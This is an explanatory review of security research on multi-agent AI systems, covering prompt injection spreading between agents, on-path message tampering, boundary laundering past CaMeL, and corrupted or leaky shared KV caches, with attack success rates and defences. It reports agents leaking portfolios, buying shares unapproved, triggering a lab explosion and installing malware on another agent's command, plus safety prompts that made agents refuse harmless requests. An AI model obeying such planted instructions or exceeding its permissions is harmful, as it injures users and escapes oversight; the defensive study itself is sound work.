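Both attacks require the client to have already connected to a malicious agent. For the purchase, the attacker also had to know which tools the financial assistant had, from public information or an attack like the first one, and the purchasing tool had to work without the customer's approval. Unit 42 sells products that defend against such attacks, but it had not seen the technique used outside its own tests. The two demonstrations show that an agent can cause financial harm through a conversation that the protocol permits, but not how often the attack would work against other models or better-designed assistants.

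Unit 42 says this is not a flaw in A2A itself. The same attack could work over any connection in which agents remember earlier messages, including one an engineer wrote by hand. The risk is lower when one administrator controls all the agents. A2A matters because it is meant for agents that no single administrator controls, and because it makes connecting to them easy.

TLS, authentication and a signed card would not have stopped either demonstration, because the research agent was a compromised endpoint.

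Unit 42 considers human approval of sensitive actions the most effective defence. The approval request has to appear in a fixed part of the interface, or in a separate system, where the model cannot influence it. This would have given the customer a chance to refuse the purchase. The leak is harder to prevent this way, because no single answer was obviously a sensitive action. A person would have to approve the assistant's answers to the research agent, which would take up most of the time saved by delegating.

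Another defence compares each incoming instruction with the customer's original request and ends the session if they diverge. This check could plausibly have stopped the share purchase, which has little to do with a news briefing. It could miss a question about which companies the customer has invested in, because that is relevant to the briefing even though the answer is confidential. Unit 42 also recommends showing users what the agents are doing while they work, which helps only if users are watching. It reports no tests of these defences.

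A simpler precaution is to have a subagent without access to the portfolio or the purchasing tool talk to the outside agent. The subagent could still return a misleading summary, but it couldn't leak the portfolio or buy shares itself. The briefing would be less personal because the research agent wouldn't know what the customer owned, but that seems a small loss for general market news.

### What tests of other protocols add

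Messages can also change in transit between two honest agents, and signing each message would reveal the change. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, 2025) recommends making such protection mandatory. It compares three protocols using a list of 14 vulnerabilities in authentication, authorization, integrity, confidentiality and availability. Its threat model includes attackers who intercept traffic, reuse access tokens or forge the information attached to a message.

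Louck and colleagues tested two of the protocols. CORAL, which combines agent messaging with blockchain payments, did well at validating messages and keeping sessions separate, but its gateway for streaming updates had serious faults in authentication and authorization. ACP allowed developers to sign the parts of a message but did not require it. In less strict configurations, they found that messages lost their integrity and data leaked. They propose combining CORAL's architecture with compulsory integrity checks on every message.

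Louck and colleagues assessed A2A only from published literature, so their results do not include an attack on a working A2A system. Their comparison also became outdated quickly. The paper is dated 7 November 2025, about three months after ACP merged into A2A and four months before A2A's version 1.0. The faults in CORAL were in its public software at the time, and its developers could fix them without redesigning the protocol.

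Louck and colleagues also write that A2A protects the integrity of messages with RSA signatures, a common type of digital signature, but the current version, 1.0, defines signatures only for Agent Cards. Their recommendation therefore applies more directly to today's A2A than to A2A as they describe it.

The three researchers' affiliations, Ariel University and the Jerusalem College of Technology, are academic and show no commercial tie to a tested protocol. However, the researchers have a professional interest in the subject, since Louck and colleagues had earlier proposed changes to how A2A handles sensitive data.

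I think the case for mandatory message signatures is fairly strong when messages pass through relays or when companies may later dispute what an agent asked for. The main difficulty is managing the keys, because each company has to learn which keys belong to its partners and stop accepting stolen ones. Signatures also would not have prevented the share purchase. The tests of ACP show what can happen when protection is optional and developers leave it off. A2A makes card signatures, duplicate detection and webhook credentials optional, but those tests don't measure how often A2A's users go without them.

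*Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) compares MCP and A2A with two other protocols. In Agora, agents negotiate their own message formats, while the Agent Network Protocol (ANP) has built-in identity and encryption layers. The researchers, from the University of New Brunswick and Mastercard, identify twelve protocol-level risks. They judge the likelihood and impact of each at three stages, when developers create, operate and update a system.

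In their comparison, Anbiaee and colleagues assess A2A by analysing its design and drawing on earlier research. They cite a study in which Habler and colleagues emphasise weaknesses in Agent Card management, the integrity of task execution, and authentication. These weaknesses fit the gaps in version 1.0, where a client may accept an unsigned card and has little evidence of how a remote agent did its work. Anbiaee and colleagues conclude from the earlier studies that A2A needs formal threat models, stronger cryptography and practical tests.

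They ran experiments only on MCP, connecting several servers at once and measuring how often the system ran a tool from the wrong provider. This can happen because MCP does not require a check of who supplied the tool. The equivalent failure in A2A would be a coordinator that gives a task to an agent with a lookalike card. Repeating the experiment with signed and unsigned cards would show how much the optional signature protects clients in practice.

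## Text messages that are altered or carry hostile instructions

A developer who runs every agent in a team doesn't need Agent Cards or a list of approved partners, and may let the agents act on each other's free text without checking it. Skipping the check saves tokens and time. In the earlier example, eight agents exchanging 500-token messages for ten rounds read 280,000 tokens. A separate model that inspected each message once before delivery would read another 40,000, about 14% more, and delay every message. Without such a model, the receiving agent has to detect wrong or hostile messages itself.

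### An attacker between two agents

*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tests how much damage an on-path attacker can do by changing only the messages sent to one agent. The attacker knows the team's task, but not which models the agents use or how they are connected, and it cannot tamper with the agents or their tools. A language model carries out the attack by reading each intercepted message, judging how far its last attempt succeeded, and writing a new instruction to suit the victim's role.

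The teams ran on AutoGen and Camel, two software frameworks for building groups of agents, and by default every agent used OpenAI's GPT-4o. In a chain, three agents passed their work along in order. In a tree, two parent agents each received a summary from two children. In a complete network, three agents could all write to each other, and in a random one, four agents got new connections for each task. The attacker tried to make the team give a wrong answer, add an unwanted function to a program, or refuse the task. These are the success rates with AutoGen:

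| Team structure | Wrong answer to a biology question | Unwanted function in a program | Refusal to answer a biology question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 93.1% | 95.2% | 96.3% |
| Tree | 40.7% | 90.4% | 93.7% |
| Complete | 43.9% | 96.3% | 94.9% |
| Random | 51.5% | 82.6% | 89.2% |

Changing one agent's incoming messages was enough because the victim turned the planted instruction into an answer of its own, which its teammates then received as a genuine message from another agent on the team. In a chain, the last agent never sees what the first one wrote, so it can't compare that with the victim's version. Agents that can discuss the answer have a better chance of catching the error. The wrong answers were also easy to notice, since the attack moved the answer letter four places and turned B into F. When an attack adds an extra function to a program instead, the program still works, so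 the other agents have less reason to object.

In the complete network, targeting the third agent to speak instead of the second also raised the success rate for wrong answers from 43.9% to 95.3%, presumably because less discussion remained in which anyone could object.

He and colleagues also attacked MetaGPT and ChatDev, two systems whose agents play the staff of a software company. MetaGPT works as a chain with no step for monitoring or correction, and the attack put the unwanted function into its programs in 75.7% to 100% of cases. In ChatDev, the attack never worked through the agents playing the chief executive and the chief product officer, but through the chief technology officer and the programmer it succeeded in 45.4% to 69.3% of cases. He and colleagues attribute ChatDev's resistance to its practice of fixing the goal and output of each phase. That may be only part of the reason,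 because the two agents through which the attack failed take no direct part in writing the code.

Integrity checks would have stopped all of these attacks if the attacker really was outside the team. Encryption would also have hidden the conversation that the attacker used to tailor its instructions. The attacker could still block messages, which would stall the team but wouldn't put unwanted code in its program. TLS is enough when two agents connect directly, but not when their messages pass through a relay that the attacker controls. He et al. tested none of these protections.

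The success rates still matter when connections are secure, because an attacker who controls one agent can send the next one the same text under a valid key. But the rates are less precise than they look. The paper gives GPT-4o as the attacker's default model but elsewhere attributes the 43.9% result to an attacker using the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. The Camel results for the tree and the complete network are also reversed from one table to another, so only AutoGen figures appear here. Every model tested came from OpenAI's GPT family.

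Misleading text still affects newer models. In *Under the Influence* (2026), agents performed significantly worse when they received malicious advice while working. Claude Opus 4.8's performance fell by 75% in web navigation but by only 10% in merging code, so a model that resists bad advice in one kind of work may not resist it in another.

### An instruction that spreads through a laboratory

In *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025), the attacker did not need access to the messages between agents. The study simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents, including a manager called Atlas and a robot engineer called Deng. Atlas received an ordinary research task and began to delegate it. After the team had processed two messages, the researchers sent a hostile instruction to one of the other five agents, chosen at random. The instruction was meant to make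 the laboratory's robot carry out a reaction that would cause an explosion. The researchers did not send it directly to Deng because Deng would probably have obeyed at once, without passing anything on.

The agents used five OpenAI models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and two versions of GPT-4o. Peigné and colleagues wrote 12 hostile instructions and ran each three times per model, for 180 runs per defence.

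Two of the defences added a safety instruction to every agent's standing instructions. The passive version told agents to be wary of suspicious messages, and the active version also told them to try to stop such messages from spreading. The other two defences were "vaccines", false memories placed at the start of an agent's history. The passive vaccine showed the agent refusing a hostile request, and the active one showed it also warning the other agents afterwards. The requests in these memories were unrelated to explosions. One asked the agent to send the laboratory's microscope to some address.

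To measure the cost, the researchers gave agents odd but harmless instructions and counted how often they complied.

| Defence | Explosions in 180 runs | Harmless instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 87.1% |
| Passive safety instruction | 23 | 52.3% |
| Active safety instruction | 22 | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 30 | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 18 | 87.6% |

The active vaccine more than halved the number of explosions with no measurable downside, so only the safety instructions came with the "tax" in the paper's title. The differences among the best three defences are too small to rank them.

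The averages also hide large differences between models. Both safety instructions prevented every explosion with the later version of GPT-4o, but its compliance with harmless requests fell from 91.7% to 26.1% with the passive instruction and 16.7% with the active one. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, explosions rose from 5 in 36 runs to 10 with one safety instruction and 12 with the other. GPT-4o mini caused 18 explosions in 36 runs with or without the passive vaccine. A developer who switches a team of agents to another model would therefore have to test the defence again.

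Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that compliance with odd requests is a rough measure of collaboration. An agent that questions a strange order may be doing its job well, and the study did not measure whether the laboratory finished its research.

Message authentication would not have stopped the spread, because every agent that passed on the instruction would have used its own valid key. It could have blocked the researchers' original message if they had no key, but it could not have blocked the same words on a web page that an agent had to read. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes the same pattern in three earlier studies, where the attacker never needed access to the channel because compromised agents relayed the instruction through their normal interface.

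Filters that look for known hostile text would also work poorly, because the agents usually reworded the instruction, sometimes as a routine work order. The version that reached Deng could look quite different from the original.

How far such content spreads depends on the task. In *INFA-Guard* (2026), which tested teams built on GPT-4o mini, misleading content affected 59.3% of agents answering common-sense questions but only 18.0% of those solving mathematics problems. A wrong answer in mathematics may be easier for the next agent to check. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) replays publicly reported incidents on a newer model, GPT-5.6-luna, using fake accounts and data. In one incident, which involved balances sent from a multi-agent system, 20 of 30 runs ended in harm, compared with none of 60 when a control was in place.

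### Do agents obey each other more readily than people?

The claim that 82% of models carry out commands from another agent that they refuse from a user comes from *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025). Its original experiment covered 17 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, two Claude 4 models and several from the Gemini, Mistral, Llama and Qwen families. Each model acted as a technical assistant that could run commands on a computer, and the attack was meant to make it install malicious software. Seven models installed the software when the command came from the user, nine when it was hidden in a document they looked up, and fourteen when it came from another agent that had read such a document.

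Fourteen of the 17 models (82%) obeyed the agent, but six of them had also obeyed the user. Only the other eight refused the user and then obeyed the agent. They make up 47% of all the models, or 80% of the ten that refused the user. The count may be nine, because the paper records Llama 3 8B as obeying the user in one table and refusing in another. Gemini 2.5 Flash obeyed the user and the document but not the agent.

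The comparison also varied more than who sent the command. When another agent called the assistant, the assistant had different standing instructions, and the calling agent may have reworded the command before passing it on.

A revised version of the paper weakens the contrast further. It reports tests of 18 models, each with six variants of the malicious prompt. All 18 obeyed another agent and 17 also obeyed the user, so only one model showed the pattern suggested by the 82% figure, obeying an agent but not the user. Models may still obey another agent more often than a user, or after fewer attempts, but the revised counts mainly show that most of these models would run a dangerous command for either.

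*Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test on newer models. Six models were given 49 harmful tasks, first directly and then through a principal agent that could delegate to a subordinate running on the same model. The share of tasks carried out in full rose from 30.6% to 77.6% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 14.3% to 63.3% for Qwen3-Max. It barely changed for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5, and fell from 20.4% to 4.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. For GPT-5, it rose from 22.5% to 36.7% with a copy of itself as the principal, and to 61.2% with a more permissive principal.

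Some of this increase may not be harmful. Ying and colleagues counted a task as fully executed if the subordinate did everything the principal asked, and principals often removed the harmful part before delegating. GPT-5 passed on harmful intent in only 1 of the 49 tasks, yet its subordinate fully executed 18. Ying and colleagues conclude that principals often failed to remove all of the harmful content, but some of those 18 instructions may have been safe. Unlike the single agents, the principals also worked under pressure to finish. The DeepSeek result is more convincing because its principal passed on harmful intent in 65.3% of tasks, and its subordinate, once it had tools, made malicious tool calls in the same share of tasks.

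So the newer evidence doesn't support a general rule that agents trust each other more than they trust people. The choice of model matters a great deal, including for attacks that plant instructions in outside content. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), such attacks succeeded in 60.0% of cases against Gemini 3 Pro, 35.9% against GPT-5.4 and 4.0% against a Claude Opus model. In a team that mixes models, the most vulnerable one may give an attacker the easiest way in.

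### Keeping instructions apart from data

Vaccines and safety instructions still rely on the model to recognise a hostile message. CaMeL, a defence that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, relies instead on the structure of the system, dividing an agent's work between two language models. The planning model receives the user's request but no outside content, and writes a short program listing the steps to take. The quarantined model reads outside content, for example to summarise it, but has no tools. Ordinary software then runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from. Hostile text cannot add a step to the program, though it can still distort a summary.

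Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, found that this protection can fail when agents work together, even if they all use CaMeL. They asked an orchestrator, the agent in charge, to send a colleague named Julie a summary of some job applications. A database agent fetched the applications, one of which contained a hostile instruction. The orchestrator's planning model never saw the instruction, but the orchestrator's program pasted the summary into the message it sent to a third agent, roughly "send this summary to Julie". The third agent treated the whole message as a request from its user. Its planning model therefore read the hostile instruction as part of the request and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. All three agents ran on GPT-5.2.

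Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to the next. They prove that it can happen in any team of two or more agents that call other agents as tools, if one tool returns untrusted text and agents can include a tool's output in their requests to each other. Under these conditions, there is a user request that lets the untrusted text affect another agent's plan.

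Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each handoff two separate channels, one for the instruction and one for data under labels such as "content" and "recipient". The receiving agent's planning model receives the instruction and can refer to the labels, but it doesn't receive the data. The software blocks any program that puts tool output into the instruction, and it keeps a record of where the data came from as the data moves between agents.

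In the shop's case, the coordinator might plan to get the subagent's report, have a quarantined model draft a change to the date code, apply the change and run the tests. A line in the release notes recommending an extra package could not add an installation step to the plan, but it could still influence the draft, so the developer would also need a rule about what the new code may contain. CaMeL supports such rules, but Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their experiments without any.

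They tested five models on tasks into which attackers had inserted hostile instructions, with 949 attacks per model. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% succeeded with CaMeL on each agent separately, and none succeeded with multi-CaMeL. The difference between the last two is about nine attacks out of 4,745. However, the tasks came from a test for single agents, so the results are weak evidence of how well these defenses would stop an attacker who deliberately targets the boundary between agents.

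The average without CaMeL also comes mostly from two older models, GPT-4.1, where 36.1% of attacks worked, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, where 24.6% did. Only 1.5% worked on Claude Fable 5 and none on GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that the zero doesn't mean GPT-5.5 is immune, since attackers who adapted their methods in a large public competition succeeded against every leading model tested.

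Agents complete considerably fewer tasks with these defenses. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks without attacks, putting CaMeL on each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the two strongest models, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most of the loss therefore comes from securing each agent, and protecting the handoffs as well adds little.

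Most failures happened because an agent had to commit to a plan before seeing the data. If the release notes turned out to refer to a separate guide, an ordinary subagent could open it, but a CaMeL agent could do so only if its program had allowed for that. Sometimes a subagent could not find the requested records and returned similar ones, such as records from another period, and the parent's program continued with them. These failures reduce efficiency in a different way from extra tokens, and a developer whose model already resists nearly all known attacks may be unwilling to give up 14 points for the guarantee.

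So far, the guarantee covers only teams arranged as a tree, with requests going down and results coming back, and not agents that write to each other as equals or share memory. Hostile data can still determine which of two planned steps an agent takes, and the current software can miss some indirect ways in which data influences a program. The guarantee also depends on every agent following the scheme. A2A lets a client send structured data separately from text, but it gives the client no way to make another company's agent keep the two apart.

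### Limiting what a message can do

An easier precaution is to give each agent only the tools its job needs. *The Dark Side of LLMs* reports a small test of this on three models. When the called agent could only check whether another computer was reachable, the attack through a second agent failed every time, because the called agent took the computer's address from the message and ignored the rest. When the researchers gave it a more flexible tool that could also start other programs, the attack succeeded on all three models. Both tools had names that suggested a narrow use, so a developer has to check everything a tool can do, including its rarely used options.

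Another approach checks each action before an agent carries it out. *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) compared four defences: security warnings in the agents' instructions, a monitor that judges each action separately, a guardian agent that also remembers earlier actions, and the two-model split on which CaMeL is based. In one coding test, the monitor and the guardian each cut a compromised agent's success rate by 60 percentage points. Neither measurably helped when several agents colluded, and no defence worked against every attack in the study. The attacks followed fixed templates, so an attacker who adapted to the monitor might do better.

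Adding warnings to an agent's instructions is easy, but the effects are unpredictable. Ying and colleagues tried a form of accountability tracing, which cut DeepSeek-V3.2's harmful delegation from 65.3% to 6.1% but raised GPT-5's rate of full execution from 36.7% to 53.1%.

These measures help little against a message that is false but contains no instruction. Wang, Chen and Gong (2026), in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, studied a manager that gives the same subtask to several agents and combines their answers. With existing ways of combining answers, malicious agents could mislead the manager in up to 100% of cases. Their defence, SecMAS, converts each answer into numbers that represent its meaning and picks the one most similar to a large enough group of the others. It stopped all the attacks they tried, including some designed against it, and performed about as well as the existing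 methods when there was no attack.

SecMAS works only if most of the agents are honest, and it requires the developer to pay to run several agents on one job. It also assumes that honest agents tend to agree on the right answer. If the shop's coordinator sent five honest subagents to read the same altered release notes, all five might recommend the same harmful package.

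## Agents that share internal memory instead of text

Comparing five reports, scanning one for a suspicious phrase and asking a person to read it are only possible if the reports are in words. Agents that run on copies of the same model can communicate without words. The sender passes on its KV cache, the keys and values it has stored for everything it has processed, and the receiver continues from there. This is the simplest form of latent communication. Researchers have also combined latent messages with text and converted caches for use by a different model, which is the case *Latent-in-the-Middle* (2026) examines.

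### How one agent continues from another's memory

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) introduced LatentMAS, which arranged four copies of a model in a chain as planner, critic, refiner and solver. The design is a common starting point for newer systems, such as *SkillMem* (2026).

The planner reads the question and its instructions, which fills its cache. It then multiplies its latest internal state, a list of a few thousand numbers, by a fixed matrix so that the result resembles a normal input. It feeds this result back in as its next input, whereas an ordinary model would turn the state into a word and feed that in. Zou and colleagues call these states latent thoughts and tried up to 80 per agent.

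The software then places the planner's cache in front of the critic's. In every layer *l* of the model,

$$K^{(l)}_{\text{critic}} \leftarrow [K^{(l)}_{\text{planner}} ; K^{(l)}_{\text{critic}}], \qquad V^{(l)}_{\text{critic}} \leftarrow [V^{(l)}_{\text{planner}} ; V^{(l)}_{\text{critic}}]$$

where *K* and *V* are the stored keys and values and the semicolon joins two lists end to end. The critic starts work as if it had already processed the planner's input and latent thoughts. It adds its own and passes on a larger cache. Only the solver writes text.

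LatentMAS used an average of 70.8% fewer output tokens than teams that exchange text when agents worked in a chain, and 83.7% fewer when one agent combined the work of several specialists. It was about four times as fast in both arrangements. On a set of competition mathematics problems, a chain of Qwen3-8B agents took 820 seconds and 8,699 output tokens with LatentMAS, compared with 3,150 seconds and 45,088 tokens with text. Both chains solved 53.3% of the problems. A single copy of the model took 450 seconds and solved 46.7%.

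Zou and colleagues describe the transfer as lossless, and prove that an agent given the cache produces the same output as one that took in its predecessor's outputs directly. The proof doesn't show whether the predecessor reasoned well or whether somebody changed the cache on the way. Sending text loses more information, since Liu estimates that one token carries about 15 bits, while one internal state has a raw capacity of over 40,000. Much of that capacity may hold nothing useful, but some could hold alternatives the model considered and how uncertain it was.

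A cache holds millions of numbers, so a person can't read it and a filter can't search it for hostile phrases. Zou and colleagues added a debug mode that converts latent thoughts into readable text. This helps developers trace mistakes, but a short translation can't show everything in the cache that might influence the next agent.

The cache also contains more than a report would, because in LatentMAS it includes the sender's input. The coordinator would therefore receive the release notes that the shop's subagent read. If somebody had planted an instruction in those notes, the coordinator would continue as though it had read them itself. Claude Code's scan of a subagent's final message could not help, because there would be no final message.

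### A visible statement and a hidden cache

One way to keep some oversight is to make each agent send a short text along with its cache. Brito and Baquero (2026), in *When Latent Agents Lie*, tested this arrangement on 65 questions adapted from HiddenBench, which measures how well groups combine scattered information. Some facts about each question go to every specialist, and others go to only one. In the shop's case, one subagent might have the release notes, another the error logs and a third the calendar settings, and only the combination would explain the crash.

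A planner first notes what evidence the question requires. Each specialist (there are about four per question) then reads its own facts and sends the coordinator a visible statement and a cache. A verifier can read the statements and exclude any specialist it distrusts, along with that specialist's cache. The coordinator then writes the answer. All agents in the main experiment ran on Qwen3-4B, a small open model.

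Brito and Baquero scored the answers in two ways. Exact match counts an answer only if it is the same as the reference answer. F1 gives partial credit, normally for shared words:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where *P* is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference and *R* the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. If the reference is "delivery date library" and the coordinator writes "date library", *P* is 1 and *R* is 2/3. The answer scores 0.8 on F1 and nothing on exact match.

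| Set-up | Exact match | Correct out of 65 | F1 | Estimated time per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team exchanging text | 0.231 | 15 | 0.369 | 3.0 s |
| Team sending caches | 0.338 | 22 | 0.486 | 2.4 s |
| Team sending caches, with verifier | 0.308 | 20 | 0.442 | 4.5 s |
| One agent given all the evidence as text | 0.277 | 18 | 0.403 | 0.7 s |

The gain in exact match comes from seven questions. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.015 to +0.231, so the data are compatible with no gain. If the two methods were equally accurate, a gap this large would appear about 14% of the time. The interval for F1, from +0.002 to +0.233, only just excludes zero. Larger tests give firmer support. On 7,405 questions from HotPotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, exact match was 0.450 with caches and 0.244 with text.

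But these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the medium, because the text coordinator received only short statements, while the other coordinator received caches built from all the evidence the specialists had read. Some of the gain may come from the extra evidence. The single agent that read everything as text got 18 answers right, which closes almost half of the gap, and was by far the fastest.

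The caches came to about 279 megabytes per question. Qwen3-4B stores roughly 147 kilobytes per token, so this covers some 1,900 tokens, which would fit into 8 kilobytes as plain text. The experiment did not measure delivery in a working service. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, sending 279 megabytes takes 2.2 seconds, more than three times the 0.6 seconds saved in the experiment. Sending caches therefore makes sense mainly inside one machine or over the much faster links of a data centre. There, an on-path attacker would need to get into the network or into the software that stores and moves caches.

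### Why checking the statements failed

Brito and Baquero then put one specialist per question under an attacker's control. Without an attack, the coordinator answered 21 of the 65 questions in this series correctly. When the attacker replaced part of that specialist's cache with random numbers, or greatly enlarged the numbers already there, the coordinator answered none correctly. One bad cache out of about four was enough to cause this, even though the statement sent with it could still look reasonable.

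Reversing the sign of the same numbers did no harm, leaving 23 answers correct. A specialist that argued for a wrong answer, without any tampering, had a weaker effect than the random numbers. The coordinator gave the attacker's answer to 27 questions and got 15 right, a drop small enough to be chance. *Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also found that altered caches can ruin a team's answers with no hostile text to inspect, and that changes to the handoff generally did more damage than changes inside an agent.

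The verifier missed the altered caches because it read only the statements. A specialist's statement doesn't have to match its cache, so an attacker can change the cache without changing the statement. With the verifier in place, exact match under the two destructive attacks was 0.154 and 0.138, still less than half the normal score. The small improvement probably came from excluding some corrupted specialists by chance.

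The verifier did poorly even against lies in plain text. When one specialist argued for a wrong answer, the verifier excluded 33 of the 65 liars (51%) and 89 of the 188 honest specialists (47%). It also raised the estimated time per question to 4.5 seconds, so a team that used it would have been slower than one that exchanged text.

Brito and Baquero also tested a simple filter that compared the typical size of the values in each specialist's cache with that in its peers' caches. It caught both destructive attacks on all 65 questions and excluded no honest specialist. But an attacker who kept the values at a normal size got past it every time and cut the number of correct answers from 21 to 5. A trained detector also excluded none of the 65 hostile specialists once the attacker took it into account, and the team would have scored slightly higher by dropping specialists at random.

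In the adaptive attacks, the attacker has a working copy of the coordinator's model and prepares a separate change for each question. Changes reused on other questions did little damage. But latent communication requires access to a model's internals, so developers mostly build it on open models, which an attacker can download too.

### Authenticating a cache

A message authentication code (MAC) lets the receiver check that a cache is the one the sender tagged. Unlike a filter, it doesn't depend on an estimate of what a normal cache looks like. Brito and Baquero attach the code to a manifest, a short record that describes the cache and the message it belongs to.

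When a specialist finishes, its software runs the cache through SHA-256, a function that turns data of any length into a short digest. Changing a single number in the cache changes the digest. The software writes the digest and five other fields into the manifest, always in the same format. It then computes a tag from the manifest and a secret key, using a standard method called HMAC-SHA256.

| Field in the manifest | What a mismatch reveals |
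|---|---|
| Specialist's identity | A cache passed off as another specialist's |
| Question and session | A genuine cache replayed from a different job |
| Model's identity | A cache labelled as coming from the wrong model |
| Fingerprint of the visible statement | A statement that somebody edited or swapped |
| Description of the number arrays | A cache whose layout or format has changed |
| Digest of the cache | Any change to the numbers |

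The receiving software recomputes the fingerprints of the statement and cache it received and compares them with those in the manifest. It also checks that the identities and session are as expected, and recomputes the tag with its own copy of the key. The coordinator uses the cache only if everything matches. This ties each statement to one cache but doesn't establish that the two agree in meaning. The manifest also lacks a serial number, which agents would need to prevent replay if they exchanged several caches in one session.

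If a check fails, the coordinator can either drop the specialist or ignore its cache and use its visible statement. The better choice seems to depend on the task. On HiddenBench, dropping one specialist per question gave an exact match of 0.338, while using the statement gave 0.185. On 100 HotPotQA questions, using the statement was marginally better, at 0.460 against 0.450. Both HotPotQA scores were close to the normal 0.470 and far above the 0.160 the team scored using the altered caches. An attacker who can't forge a tag can still make the check fail by changing one number, which deprives the coordinator of that specialist's cache.

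The check accepted all 774 honest payloads and rejected all 295 altered ones. This test was weaker than it sounds, because the earlier runs had not kept the full caches, so Brito and Baquero replayed recorded descriptions of them. In separate tests on actual arrays, the software accepted an unaltered array and rejected a change to a single value, a wrong session and a wrong key. A correctly programmed MAC should get a perfect score, so these results mainly show that the program works.

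Cryptography takes almost no time for short text messages, but caches are far larger. If the coordinator's processor fingerprints one gigabyte per second, checking 279 megabytes would take almost 0.3 seconds, nearly half the time that sending caches saved. Brito and Baquero did not measure this delay, and faster hardware or several processors would reduce it. But a developer who adopted latent communication for speed would have a reason to leave out the check.

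### A valid tag on a harmful cache

The MAC stops the attacks described above only if somebody alters the cache after an honest specialist has tagged it. In the experiments the attacker controlled the specialist, so the attacker could tag the harmful numbers with the specialist's valid key, and the coordinator's answers would be just as wrong. Brito and Baquero acknowledge this limit and use the damage from those attacks only to show how much a team could recover if the same changes happened in transit.

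Protecting a channel means that the coordinator receives exactly what the specialist sent. The coordinator still has to decide whether to rely on it, which depends on who controls the specialist and what the specialist has read.

When agents communicate in text, a developer has some ways to limit what a misled agent can pass on. For example, Multi-CaMeL keeps outside data away from the model that plans the next agent's actions. It's not obvious how to make that separation when agents share a cache, because the receiving model takes in the sender's instructions, data and reasoning together as its own memory. The developer can still restrict the coordinator's tools, for example by letting it propose changes to the code but not publish them.

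### Removing private information

Encryption keeps outsiders from reading a cache in transit, but the receiving agent has to decrypt it. An attacker who controls that agent, or the logs where a system stores its caches, can try to reconstruct what the sender read. The shop's subagent might report only that a date field is missing, while its cache still reflects a customer's address from the error message.

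Asif, Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *LCGuard*, change the cache before it leaves the sender. Their software passes the keys through a small network:

$$K_{\text{sent}} = K + W_2 \, \sigma(W_1 \, \mathrm{LN}(K))$$

LN puts the numbers in *K* on a common scale. The matrix *W*₁ compresses them to a quarter of their original width, *σ* applies a fixed nonlinear function, and *W*₂ expands the result back to full width. The software adds this correction to the original keys and does the same for the values. The original *K* remains in the sum, so compression alone hides nothing, and the protection depends on learning a correction that masks the private details.

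To learn it, Asif and colleagues train two systems against each other. A decoder tries to reconstruct the private inputs from the caches that agents send. The small network then adjusts its correction to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} - \beta \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$$

where the first term measures the team's errors on its task, the second measures the decoder's errors, and *β* sets how much weight privacy receives. The two take turns, so the network has to defeat a decoder that keeps improving. The decoder isn't needed once training ends.

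One test used a chain of four Qwen3-4B agents on PrivacyLens, a benchmark that measures whether agents reveal information inappropriate to the context. Another language model judged whether each reconstruction had the same meaning as the private input.

| Protection | Private inputs recovered | Task accuracy | Helpfulness (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 72.0% | 0.780 |
| Training agents not to disclose private information in their output | 84.5% | 70.0% | 0.612 |
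| Adding random noise to caches | 33.2% | 42.0% | 0.285 |
| LCGuard | 21.6% | 71.0% | 0.710 |

Training the agents to be discreet hardly reduced what the decoder could recover. An agent can keep a secret out of its answer and still pass it on in its cache. LCGuard reduced what the decoder could recover much more, but it lowered accuracy by one percentage point and helpfulness by somewhat more. In a speed test on another benchmark, it reduced the speedup over text from 4.1 times to 3.6 times.

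More than a fifth of the private inputs remained recoverable, which would be too many if they were passwords. The share also depends on the size of the attacker's decoder. In a further test that gave privacy less weight, a small decoder recovered 28.5% and the largest recovered 36.5%, and a real attacker could train a larger one. Asif and colleagues also tested other models, but for Qwen3-8B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model they list identical recovery and helpfulness figures on two benchmarks under all five methods they compared. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, so the Qwen3-4B results are safer to rely on.

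Leaving private details out of the sender's input is safer still, so LCGuard is mainly useful when the sender needs those details for its own task but the receiver doesn't.

### A watermark inside the numbers

Compromised agents are also a target of KVMARK, which hides a secret pattern in the cache. Beheshti and Xu (2026), in *KVMARK*, call it a fragile watermark, meaning one that should break when somebody tampers with the data. In each layer, a secret key selects 16 of the 128 positions in every list of keys or values. The software raises or lowers the number at each selected position by a small amount. For the values,

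$$\tilde V_{h,s,j} = V_{h,s,j} + \alpha \, \sigma_{h,s,j}$$

where *h* is the attention head, *s* the token, *j* one of the selected positions and *α* the size of the change. The key determines whether each *σ* is +1 or −1. A checker with the same key regenerates the pattern and measures how strongly the cache correlates with it. A score above 0.01 passes.

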